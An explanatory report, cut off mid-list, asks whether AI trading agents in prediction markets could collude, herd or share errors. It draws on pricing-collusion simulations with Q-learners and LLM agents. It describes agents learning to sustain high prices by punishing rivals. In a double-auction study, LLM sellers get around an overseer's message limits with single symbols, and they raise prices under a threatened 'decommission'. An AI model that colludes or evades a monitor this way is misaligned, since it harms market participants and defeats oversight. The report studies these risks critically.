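# Could AI forecasting agents in automated markets learn to collude or herd?

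## How do prediction markets work, and how much do AI agents trade in them?

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Observers read the price as a probability. If a contract that pays $1 when a central bank cuts interest rates in March trades at 62 cents, the implied chance of a cut is about 62%. New Yorkers traded election outcomes on the street from the 1880s to the 1940s, as Crane and Strumpf recount in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). The two largest exchanges today are Kalshi, which the US commodities regulator licenses, and Polymarket, which settles its trades on a public blockchain.

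Programs have traded on prediction markets for years, and since early 2026 some have been AI models that research a question and place their own bets. A price reflects what traders know only to the extent that they act on it and compete with one another. If AI agents jointly hold back from trading on what they know, copy the market price, share the same mistakes or manipulate the price for profit, it still looks like a probability but is less reliable.

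### From a contract to a probability

In a standard contract, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and a No share pays the reverse. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely values a Yes share at 70 cents, and so expects to profit by buying below that price or selling above it. Traders who disagree keep trading until none of them wants to trade further, and the price at that point is the forecast.

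A market's price is only a rough guide to probability, because where it settles depends on how much money is behind each opinion. Crane and Strumpf use a benchmark in which the price is the average belief weighted by dollars, so $9,000 behind a belief of 60% and $1,000 behind a belief of 20% give a price of 56 cents. A few traders with large stakes can therefore set the price, and if those traders are programs, the forecast mostly reflects their estimates.

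Prediction markets can forecast well when enough money is at stake. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts using the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Over the last month of the 2024 US presidential race, four market-based forecasts scored between 0.166 and 0.185, while three poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252. Because this was a single race, the scores mostly reflect how strongly each forecast favoured the winner. In 24 House of Representatives contests, where Kalshi's contracts drew only $236,000 in total, FiveThirtyEight's polling model scored 0.192, better than Kalshi's 0.241.

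### Order books and automated market makers

On an exchange with an order book, traders deal with each other. Each posts an offer to buy (a bid) or to sell (an ask), and the exchange pairs bids and asks when their prices meet. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread. Traders who keep offers posted on both sides to earn the spread are called market makers. With event contracts, the exchange can also pair two buyers, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) describes. If one trader bids 60 cents for Yes and another bids 40 cents for No, Polymarket takes the combined dollar, creates one Yes share and one No share, and gives each buyer the share they bid for.

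An order book works badly when few people trade, since a newcomer may find nobody to deal with. An automated market maker removes the need for a partner. It is a program that always quotes a price and moves it by formula after each trade. The standard formula in prediction markets is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson devised. It starts from a cost function:

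C(q) = b · log( Σ exp(q_i / b) )

Here q_i is the number of shares of outcome i that traders have bought, log is the natural logarithm, and b is a constant that the operator picks. A trade costs the change in C that it causes. The price of outcome i is the slope of C with respect to q_i, which equals exp(q_i / b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so the prices add up to 1.

In a Yes/No market with b = 100 and no trades yet, both prices are 0.50 and C is 100 · log 2, or about 69.31. If a trader buys 20 Yes shares, C rises to 100 · log(exp(0.2) + 1), about 79.81, so the trader pays about $10.50, or 52.5 cents a share. The new Yes price is exp(0.2) / (exp(0.2) + 1), about 0.55. The operator risks a loss to keep the market always open, but however much people trade, that loss is at most b · log n for a market with n outcomes, or $69.31 here (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of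 Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). A larger b makes the price harder to move and raises this maximum loss.

The operator's money buys honest forecasts, at least in principle. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which a lone forecaster expects to earn most by reporting its true belief. The Brier score is one, if the forecaster pays the score as a penalty. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.25 for reporting 90% to look decisive. The LMSR applies a rule of this kind to trades. A trader who moves the Yes price from p to r ends up with b · log(r/p) if the event happens and b · log((1−r)/(1−p)) if it does not. This payoff is the new price's logarithmic score minus the old one's, so the market maker in effect pays each trader for improving on the last price and charges for making it worse.

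The table follows a trader who believes the true chance is 55% and finds the price at 0.50, again with b = 100.

| Buys until the price reaches | Yes shares | Cost (all lost if No) | Profit if Yes | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.525 | 10.0 | $5.13 | $4.88 | +$0.38 |
| 0.55 | 20.1 | $10.54 | $9.53 | +$0.50 |
| 0.60 | 40.5 | $22.31 | $18.23 | −$0.01 |
| 0.65 | 61.9 | $35.67 | $26.24 | −$1.62 |

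The trader does best by stopping at 0.55, the probability they believe. This holds for one trader making one trade with nothing else at stake. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who coordinate their reports can sometimes score higher as a group than they would by reporting honestly.

According to Aldridge, the two big exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, now use order books, although Polymarket began with an automated market maker and switched once trading volume arrived. Nobody subsidises accurate prices on an order book, so one trader's gain is another's loss, less fees. Rival traders also set the quotes and can choose to keep the spread wide, which an automated market maker's formula cannot do. Findings from simulated LMSR markets therefore need some adjustment before they apply to Kalshi or Polymarket.

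### Scripts, learners and language models

A scripted bot follows rules a programmer wrote in advance. A typical rule is arbitrage. If Yes costs 55 cents and No costs 42, the bot buys both for 97 cents and collects $1 when the market resolves. Saguillo and colleagues estimated that traders made about $40 million on Polymarket from this and related mispricings between April 2024 and April 2025. DL News reported that the top three wallets in the study made $4.2 million on more than 10,200 bets, a pace that suggests software. Such a script cannot learn to collude, though its author could program it to.

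A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Most of the theory of machine collusion concerns such agents. They are hard to train on a real prediction market because every experimental trade spends real money. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls large-scale training on real markets infeasible. A developer could still train an agent in a simulator and then let it trade on a real market.

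An LLM agent is a large language model that reads the state of the market as text and chooses trades or forecasts. It can start without any practice in that market. In some designs, the model issues the orders itself, but in Raven-Agent, which Wang and colleagues built, the model only estimates a probability, and ordinary code picks the bets and their size.

The investing app Public goes further in that direction. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* that Public's AI turns a customer's request into a set of rules, which run as fixed code once the customer approves them. Public's "agent" is therefore a scripted bot when it trades, so it cannot learn to collude with its rivals. But many customers who ask the same model for a strategy could well end up with similar rules.

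### Four ways the price can go wrong

Tacit collusion occurs when participants limit competition without an agreement because any that competed harder would be punished. Suppose two market-making agents both value a contract at 50 cents, and both offer to buy at 45 and sell at 55. Either could take all the business by quoting 49 and 51, but neither does, because each has learned that the other would respond with a long period of quotes so tight that nobody earns anything. The competitive benchmark is the outcome in which no participant could gain by changing only its own action. If profits are well above that benchmark, the outcome is cartel-like, whatever the cause. It is tacit collusion only if the threat of punishment sustains those profits, since two badly trained agents might quote 45 and 55 simply because neither ever discovered that quoting 49 and 51 is more profitable.

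Herding means setting aside one's own information to follow the price or what others do. For example, an agent might find a court filing that makes a merger 70% likely, see the contract at 40 cents, conclude that other traders must know better, and forecast 40%. The price then never reflects the filing, so the next agent sees the same 40 cents and has even more reason to trust it.

Agents can also make the same mistake without watching each other. Suppose two agents run on the same language model, and both misread a contract's terms, taking "announced by June 30" to mean "completed by June 30". Each puts the chance at 20% when a careful reader would say 60%, and each sells. Their agreement looks like confirmation, but both estimates come from the same misreading. Error correlation measures how much two forecasters tend to be wrong in the same direction on the same questions, on a scale from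 −1 to 1.

Manipulation is trading or reporting meant to move a price away from what the trader believes. In the LMSR market above, an agent that believes 50% could still buy until the price reaches 0.65, but it would expect to lose about $4.72 on the shares. The purchase makes sense only if the false price earns the agent more than that elsewhere, for instance through a side bet whose payout depends on the quoted odds. A trader can also manipulate the event that settles the contract instead of the contract's price. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds signs of this in Polymarket's short-lived contracts on whether a cryptocurrency will go up or down, concentrated in bitcoin. Trading in those contracts totals tens of millions of dollars a day.

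### Who is trading now

Anyone can read every Polymarket trade on the blockchain, wallet by wallet, but Kalshi does not release comparable user-level data (Pew Research Center, 2026). Trading has grown quickly on both exchanges, and their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). Kalshi alone handled about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly half of it in parlays (bundled bets), according to *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026).

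Brokers have begun to offer AI agents to ordinary customers. The broker Public announced a partnership with Kalshi in September 2026, and its agents can trade event contracts directly. Robinhood (2026) launched agentic trading in May for shares only and said event contracts were "coming soon". By late September it was offering millions of users agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). These announcements show who can use an agent, but not how much the agents trade.

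Trading in prediction markets is concentrated in a small share of accounts. In Kalshi's 2024 election markets, Crane and Strumpf found that accounts with more than 5,000 trades made up 0.2% of users but 78.7% of volume. The data cover 33 days, so each of these accounts averaged over 150 trades a day. Crane and Strumpf infer that their owners were either watching the market continuously or trading by algorithm. Even algorithmic trading would not show that an account was AI, because a trading algorithm in 2024 was most likely a script. On Polymarket, the top 1% of wallets account for 79.2% of the money, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

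The best estimate of how much prediction-market trading is automated covers only Polymarket. It comes from *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), an analysis by Bitquery, a company that sells blockchain data. Bitquery examined all 1.65 billion trades from September 2025 to mid-August 2026 and counted a wallet as machine-run if it placed orders in every hour of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. The 12,685 wallets that met this test, 0.5% of the total, made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. In August, 49% of the money traded was in trades with a machine-run wallet on at least one side. Bitquery treats these figures as minimums because the test misses programs that trade slowly or never trade around the clock.

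A looser test gives a much larger share. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher at the University of San Diego, labels a wallet a bot if it averages 50 trades per active day or makes 1,000 trades in total. *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, applied that rule and found that bots made up 5% of wallets and 75% of volume, as reported in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*. But an active human trader can make 1,000 trades in a year, so the rule can mislabel people as bots. Fake volume also makes any such share less reliable. Columbia University researchers estimated that wash trading, in which users rapidly buy and sell the same contracts, averaged 25% of Polymarket's activity over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume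 Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025).

None of these counts distinguishes LLM agents from simple scripts. There is no sound estimate of AI agents' share of trading on either exchange, and for Kalshi there is no comparable figure for automated trading overall.

Bitquery found that automated traders accounted for 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settling, but only 16% in markets with more than a week to run, which are the ones people consult as forecasts. According to Della Vedova's abstract, reprinted in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, automated traders were about as accurate as a coin flip but made $133 million by trading early and at good prices. Most automated traders today seem to compete on speed and execution and do little forecasting.

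Large fleets of LLM agents already trade cryptocurrency. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded their owners' real money for three weeks, all run by the same model, Qwen3-235B. They showed no skill at predicting the direction of prices. If a similar fleet moved into event contracts, thousands of accounts could trade on the same misreading of a contract's terms.

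### What Prediction Arena found

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark, is the fullest public record of LLM agents trading on real prediction markets. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each traded on Kalshi with $10,000 from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a model received prices, its holdings and its recent results. It could search the web and keep notes, and it then placed orders with no human override. No model could put more than 15% of its account into any one market.

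All six models lost money on Kalshi over the 57 days. The best, GLM-4.7, finished down 16.0% and the worst, Grok 4.1 Fast, down 30.8%. On Polymarket, where the models could choose among all the markets, the average loss was only 1.1%. That average covers just the last month and includes a model that never traded. Excluding that model, the average loss was about 1.4%. The Kalshi result is also narrow, since between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions were bets on the weather.

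Few results exist for newer models. Zhang and colleagues added four in March 2026, but tested them for only three days and with pretend money. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.22% on five trades and GLM-5 lost 4.09% on twelve, too few to tell us much about either model. They planned a full live run but do not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Raven-Agent, from July 2026, made $53.92 over 20 live predictions. In a replay of its archived decisions, it returned 15.9%, while betting a flat $10 on every forecast that seemed to beat the price lost 10.7%. Both strategies used the same forecasts, so better forecasting does not explain the gain. Those forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Wang and colleagues credit the code that chose and sized the bets. All of these models are now several releases old, so their losses are poor evidence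 about current ones.

Prediction Arena cannot show whether such agents would collude, however long it runs in this form. Zhang and colleagues note that the agents' positions were too small to influence prices, and agents need that influence to collude. In the LMSR market with b = 100, buying 20 shares moves the price by five cents. If two agents with the same good information both bought heavily, each would worsen the price for the other, so both could gain by buying slowly. With b = 100,000, the same purchase moves the price by less than a hundredth of a cent, so one agent's buying has almost no effect on the other. The agents would then gain nothing from restraint and could not detect or punish a rival who abandoned it, so they would trade the same way whether they were colluding or competing.

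Even trades too small to affect the price can reveal herding or shared errors, because both show up in an agent's forecasts. In Prediction Arena, an early version of Grok 4.20 lost 9% in a single session on February 11, when several related positions settled against it at once, and Claude Opus 4.5 had its worst day on the same date, losing 2.6%. This is a hint of correlated errors, but one bad day in common is far too little to establish them. Evidence of collusion has to come from markets where each agent's choices visibly change what its rivals earn, and researchers have studied that most closely among algorithms that set shop prices.

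## Do algorithms that set prices learn to collude?

In simulations, pricing algorithms often end up charging well above the competitive price, even when nobody tells them to collude and they cannot send each other messages. Economists disagree about why. Some algorithms punish rivals that undercut them, which is tacit collusion, while others seem never to have learned that undercutting is profitable. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reported the founding experiment, and much of the later work, including most of the work on LLM agents, reuses its simulated market.

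### The pricing game

Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 each to make. In every period both firms set a price at the same moment, customers choose, and each firm sees both prices and its own profit. The game then repeats, with no announced end. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 is

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) / [ exp((2 − p₁) / 0.25) + exp((2 − p₂) / 0.25) + 1 ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The number 0.25 sets how loyal customers are, and a smaller number would make them switch more readily to the cheaper product. With 1,000 customers, the formula gives these profits per period:

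| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $222 | $222 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $337 | $337 |
| Firm 1 charges $1.66, firm 2 charges $1.92 | $410 | $202 |

The competitive benchmark is $1.47, since neither firm can gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge $1.92. Two separate firms would struggle to hold that price in a one-off game, because either could make an extra $73 by cutting its price to $1.66.

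Repetition changes the sum. Suppose firm 2 would answer any cut by charging $1.47 for ever after. Firm 1 then gains $73 once and loses $115 in every later period. Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor δ, the weight a firm puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. It does not pay if

δ ≥ (410 − 337) / (410 − 222) ≈ 0.39

Calvano and colleagues set the discount factor δ at 0.95, which made their firms easily patient enough to sustain the monopoly price. It was unclear whether simple learning programs would find a strategy for sustaining it by trial and error.

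### How a Q-learner sets prices

Q-learning is one of the oldest and simplest kinds of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. Here the state is the pair of prices from the last period, and the action is one of 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. That makes 225 states and 3,375 cells. Each cell, Q(s, a), holds the agent's estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges price a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on.

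After each period, the agent updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ profit + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The next state is s′, and the last term is the highest value in that state's row. The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far one result shifts the estimate.

Suppose the cell for cutting to $1.66 holds $6,400. The agent cuts and earns $410, but the best cell in the next state's row is worth only $6,100, because the rival tends to cut its own price after being undercut. The new estimate for cutting is 0.85 × 6,400 + 0.15 × (410 + 0.95 × 6,100), or about $6,371, slightly less than before. Over many repetitions, a punishment that arrives next period lowers the estimated value of cutting today, although the agent has no concept of a rival or a punishment.

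An agent that always chose the highest cell would never test the others, so it also has to explore. It picks a price at random with probability ε, which shrinks as exp(−βt), where t counts periods. In the main setting, β is 0.000004, so the agent chooses at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but less than 2% of the time after a million.

### High prices and punishment

Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain:

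Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. A gain of 0 means competition and a gain of 1 means a perfect cartel. In the example above, a profit of $320 per firm gives a gain of 98/115, or 85%.

That is also the average gain in the main experiment, which covered 1,000 separate pairs of agents. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, the average gain ranged from 70% to 90%.

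The researchers forced one trained agent to undercut its rival for a single period to find out what held prices up. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then rose together to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. From a shared price of $1.78, the rival dropped to about $1.54 regardless of how deep the first cut was. Undercutting left the agent worse off in more than 95% of cases and reduced its discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average.

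The agents also priced close to the competitive level when theory predicts they should. With δ at 0.35, too low for threats to work, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of 15 prices could account for about 12 percentage points of that. Agents that could not punish because they had no memory of past prices also made only modest gains. These two checks are strong evidence that the high prices in the main experiment depended on the threat of punishment.

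Adding competitors weakened collusion but didn't end it. The gain was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Letting one firm enter and leave at random weakened collusion more. The gain fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and undercutting was profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

### Objections to the result

With typical settings, the agents' learning took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. A firm could train its software in a simulator first, but the agents' cooperation was specific to the partner they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

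The outcome also depends on the algorithm's design. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes gave agents enough knowledge of the market to calculate what every other price would have earned in each period, so the agents could update their estimates for every price at once. Frick (2026) reports in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that these agents learned much faster, but that their prices typically fell to the competitive level. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement stems from how algorithms explore, and maintained that agents that explore at random do learn genuine collusion.

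High prices can even emerge among agents that never observe a rival's price. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) studies agents that track only the average payoff from their own high price and their own low price. Suppose two such agents run identical code with no randomness, so they always try the same price in the same period. Each records $222 when both charge the low price and $337 when both charge the high price. Neither ever records what a low price earns against a high one, so both estimate that the high price is better.

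Douglas and colleagues proved that these deterministic agents always end up at the high price when they face each other. Agents that keep experimenting at random never stay at that price in the long run, and agents whose randomness fades sometimes do. The outcome resembles a cartel's, but neither agent is threatening to punish a price cut, because neither can see the other's prices. Banning algorithms from reacting to competitors' prices would therefore not prevent it.

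Frick revisited the problem of speed with a newer type of learner, soft actor-critic. It uses neural networks to estimate profits across the whole range of prices, so each observation also improves its estimates for nearby prices. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents for 50,000 periods, still almost six years if prices change hourly, and then made each agent undercut its rival once. The price cut was unprofitable in 36% of these tests. In the rest, the gain was usually no more than a few hundredths of a percent.

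The 36% figure is weaker evidence of collusion than it sounds. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of cuts were already unprofitable, because undercutting is also unprofitable at a competitive price. The average profit gain at the end was about 30%, less than the 40% that agents would earn by setting prices at random. The runs that passed the test are better evidence, because the rival punished the cut and prices then gradually recovered. Fast learning and high profits can also occur without tacit collusion. A different algorithm that Frick tried reached gains above 80% in about 5,000 periods, but it charged high prices whatever its rival did.

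### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, who compared margins at German petrol stations before and after the stations adopted pricing software. According to Frick's summary of the study, margins rose by almost a third at stations whose nearby competitors also adopted the software, and did not change significantly at stations that adopted it alone. The increase built up over about two years.

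If the software only helped stations judge demand, it should have raised margins for sole adopters too, so the contrast suggests that the programs were interacting. It does not show that they were punishing each other's price cuts. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and researchers cannot make a petrol station undercut its neighbour to see how the neighbour responds. Byrne and de Roos found that petrol retailers run by people took about as long to learn to coordinate, so the two-year delay is not specific to software.

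### Language models as sellers

LLM agents start with whatever they learned about business from their training text, so they do not need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same two-firm market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent received up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

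Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions, each run 21 times. One version repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability. The other said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Agents with the first version set much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. The hint about lower prices seems to have changed what the second group focused on. It gave them no new information, because agents with the first version could also state this when asked.

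Fish and colleagues tested whether worries about a price war kept prices high. They rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set the next price. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by about four cents on average, compared with a monopoly mark-up of 92 cents. The effect was causal but small. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's low price with several periods of lower prices, which fits punishment but could also be imitation.

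The main findings held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, so they do not depend on an outdated model. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) also found prices above the competitive level in a two-seller market. Small changes in the prompt mattered there too, with different outcomes in English and Portuguese.

### Sellers in a double auction

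Kalshi and Polymarket look more like a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both post prices, than like two shops. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) set up such a market with five LLM buyers, who valued each lot of metal at $100, and five LLM sellers, whose cost was $80. Each trade was priced midway between the matched bid and ask. Sessions lasted 30 rounds, and the paper treated $90 as the competitive price.

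| Condition (GPT-4.1 sellers) | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

When sellers could message each other, they tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices. Another LLM, acting as overseer, read the messages and could limit each one to five characters. Some sellers then sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow, to suggest a price move. Oversight lowered prices, except when a message from the chief executive threatened to "decommission" sellers with poor margins.

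Coordination did not increase the sellers' profits. Dividing total profit by the average margin suggests about 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, so the sellers' higher asks seem to have reduced their sales. The profit estimates are imprecise because each condition had only ten sessions. The $90 benchmark is also debatable because, with five buyers and five sellers each trading one lot per round, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand. A price of $96 may therefore reflect hard bargaining rather than collusion.

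### How easily collusion breaks down

Most of these experiments pitted identical agents against each other, but real competitors differ. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) varied one difference between agents at a time, using agents built on an open model from DeepSeek. They ran each combination ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, and counted prices as settled once they stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

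| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Did prices settle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient LLM agents | $1.80 | 22% | Yes |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | Yes |
| One sees rival's past prices, one does not | $1.58 | 7% | Yes |
| One LLM agent, one Q-learner still learning | $1.58 | 8% | No |
| One LLM agent, one Q-learner with learning switched off | $1.51 | 2% | No |
| One larger and one smaller LLM | $1.78 | 21% | Yes |
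| Three patient LLM agents | $2.00 | 36% | Yes |
| Four patient LLM agents | $1.63 | 11% | Yes |
| Five patient LLM agents | $1.51 | 3% | No |

Two short-sighted agents, told to care only about the current period, settled at the competitive price. Pairing one of them with a patient agent more than halved the mark-up over that price. Unequal data reduced the mark-up slightly more, and LLM agents paired with Q-learners never reached lasting coordination. A difference in model size had little effect because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

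The figures for larger groups understate how far prices stayed above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as sellers are added. The same demand formula gives about $1.37 for three sellers, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Prices were 46%, 23% and 15% above these competitive prices. The 15% figure is also based on the lowest price that any of the five sellers was charging at the end of each run. Five agents failed to coordinate on a stable price, but they did not compete the price down to $1.31 within 1,000 periods.

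Mixing different models may not reduce collusion much either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) filled four-seller markets with cheap models from four companies and ran each combination 20 times. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT sellers made no gain because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. On average, mixed markets were no less collusive than single-model ones, and adding Gemini sellers tended to raise profits. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the single-model average.

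Lee's Gemini sellers led prices upwards but responded to only about one in five new undercuts. In mixed markets, the DeepSeek and Claude sellers profited from this weak retaliation by pricing a few cents lower. Some of the high prices among LLM agents may therefore depend more on a willingness to lead and follow price increases than on the threat of retaliation.

### What changes in a prediction market

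Calvano and colleagues warned that their analysis does not apply to financial markets as it stands, and prediction markets differ even more from the pricing game. A trader who believes an event is 70% likely can buy shares at 50 cents, hold them until the contract settles and expect to make 20 cents on each, whatever other traders do in the meantime. Rivals can retaliate by making the trader's next purchase less profitable, but this does not reduce the expected gain on shares already bought. In the pricing game, rivals can always retaliate against a firm's future sales. Contracts also end, so rivals have less future profit to threaten as settlement approaches. Agents that meet in thousands of contracts could still punish a rival in one contract for what it did in an earlier one.

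Anonymity makes cheating harder to spot. Keppo and colleagues work out how much patience collusion needs when a seller detects its rival's price cut only with probability ρ. With the profits from the two-firm example, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 73 / (73 + 115ρ)

The threshold is 0.39, as before, if the rival always notices a price cut, and rises to 0.86 if it notices one cut in ten. In a prediction market, it is often hard to tell why a price moved. When a contract jumps from 40 to 55 cents, an agent cannot easily tell whether a partner has stopped colluding or an outsider has traded on news. Polymarket's public record links trades to wallets, but one trader can use several wallets.

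Entry is also easier for a trader, who needs an account and some money, than for a shop, which needs a product and customers. If existing traders leave a contract at 40 cents when the evidence supports 70, any informed newcomer can profit by correcting the price. The random-entry experiment suggests that this would weaken collusion, but its only entrant was another Q-learner that came and went, so it didn't test entry by many people with their own information.

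The pricing results carry over best to market makers on an order book, because the spread is a kind of mark-up and rivals can see at once when someone narrows it. If two agents both buy at 45 cents and sell at 55, the forecast is not necessarily biased, since the midpoint is still 50 cents. But the wide spread keeps information out of the price, because a trader who puts the chance at 54% will not pay 55 cents.

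Most forecasting agents trade against those quotes. They profit from information the price does not yet reflect, and for them restraint would mean trading on it slowly. None of the pricing experiments tests this, because no seller in them has private information about the product's value.

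## Do AI traders with private information learn to hold back together?

In simulations, AI traders that know what an asset is worth can learn to trade too little on that knowledge, which raises their profits and leaves the price further from the asset's true value. In nearly noiseless markets, they hold back because of a threat of punishment. In noisier markets there is no such threat, and they hold back because they learned to avoid large orders after unlucky results. Live prediction markets offer poor conditions for sustaining a threat of punishment, but better conditions for traders to learn the wrong lesson from bad luck.

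### The Kyle market

The standard model of trading on private information comes from the economist Albert Kyle, who published it in 1985. An asset has a value v, measured as the distance from what everyone expects, so v = 0 means there is no news. Informed traders know v. Noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, and their combined order u is random. A market maker sees only the total order and sets the price from it. With two informed traders, who order x₁ and x₂, the price is

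p = λ(x₁ + x₂ + u)

Lambda (λ) is how much the price moves for each unit ordered. The market maker can't tell informed orders from noise orders, so it picks the λ that makes the price its best guess of v.

A trader who orders x earns (v − p)x. A bigger order earns the margin on more units, but it also pushes the price towards v, which shrinks the margin for both the trader and the rival. Each competing trader ignores the rival's loss and orders v/(3λ). Two colluding traders would maximize their joint profit by ordering v/(4λ) each, so informed traders who collude trade less on what they know.

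In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) set the variances of v and u to 1 and keep λ at its competitive level, about 0.47. Competing traders then order 0.71v each, and cartel members order 0.53v each. The table gives average results when v = 1. Its last row follows from the same formulas.

| Orders | Average price | Trader 1's profit | Trader 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete (0.71 each) | 0.67 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
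| Both hold back (0.53 each) | 0.50 | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Trader 1 orders 0.80, trader 2 orders 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.298 | 0.199 |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit, and the price moves only half of the way to the true value, compared with two thirds under competition. As a rough example, suppose a contract trades at 50 cents and both traders know that the event is 80% likely. The price would rise to about 70 cents on average under competition and 65 under a cartel. Across all values of v and u, the cartel raises the price's average squared error from 0.33 to 0.47, on a scale where a price that never moved would have an error of 1.

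A market maker that noticed the traders holding back would change λ. The cartel's advantage would then shrink from 12.5% to about 6%, but the price would still move only halfway to v. The damage could be larger with more traders, because nine competing traders would bring the price 90% of the way to v, while a cartel of any size would bring it only halfway.

As in the pricing game, a trader that stops holding back earns more in the short run. In the last row of the table, trader 1 earns 12.5% more by doing so, and trader 2 loses a quarter of its profit.

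### Learning traders in a Kyle market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) ran the main experiment on this question in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. They replaced the informed traders with Q-learners, the trial-and-error programs from the pricing experiments, and had them trade a new asset each period that paid its value and expired at the period's end.

They also added what they call information-insensitive investors, who buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, whatever the news. Retail traders who follow price charts are one example. The market maker can pass orders on to these investors, and it sets the price to keep both its inventory and its pricing errors small. When there are many such investors, balancing orders matters far more to the market maker than estimating the value. The number ξ (xi) measures their presence.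 At ξ = 500, each unit ordered moves the price by about 1/500, no matter how much the orders reveal about the value. The price is then inefficient, meaning it is no longer the market maker's best guess of the value.

Each Q-learner saw the current asset's value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, but not its rival's orders. With 10 possible asset values, 31 prices and 15 order sizes, its table had 46,500 cells. The main setting had two traders and a discount factor of 0.95. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 separate sessions, and each session ran until no trader had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. That took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, or about eight months to nearly 1,600 years at one period per second.

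Dou and colleagues tracked four outcomes:

- Profit, on the same index as in the pricing experiments.
- Price informativeness, the variance of informed orders divided by the variance of noise orders.
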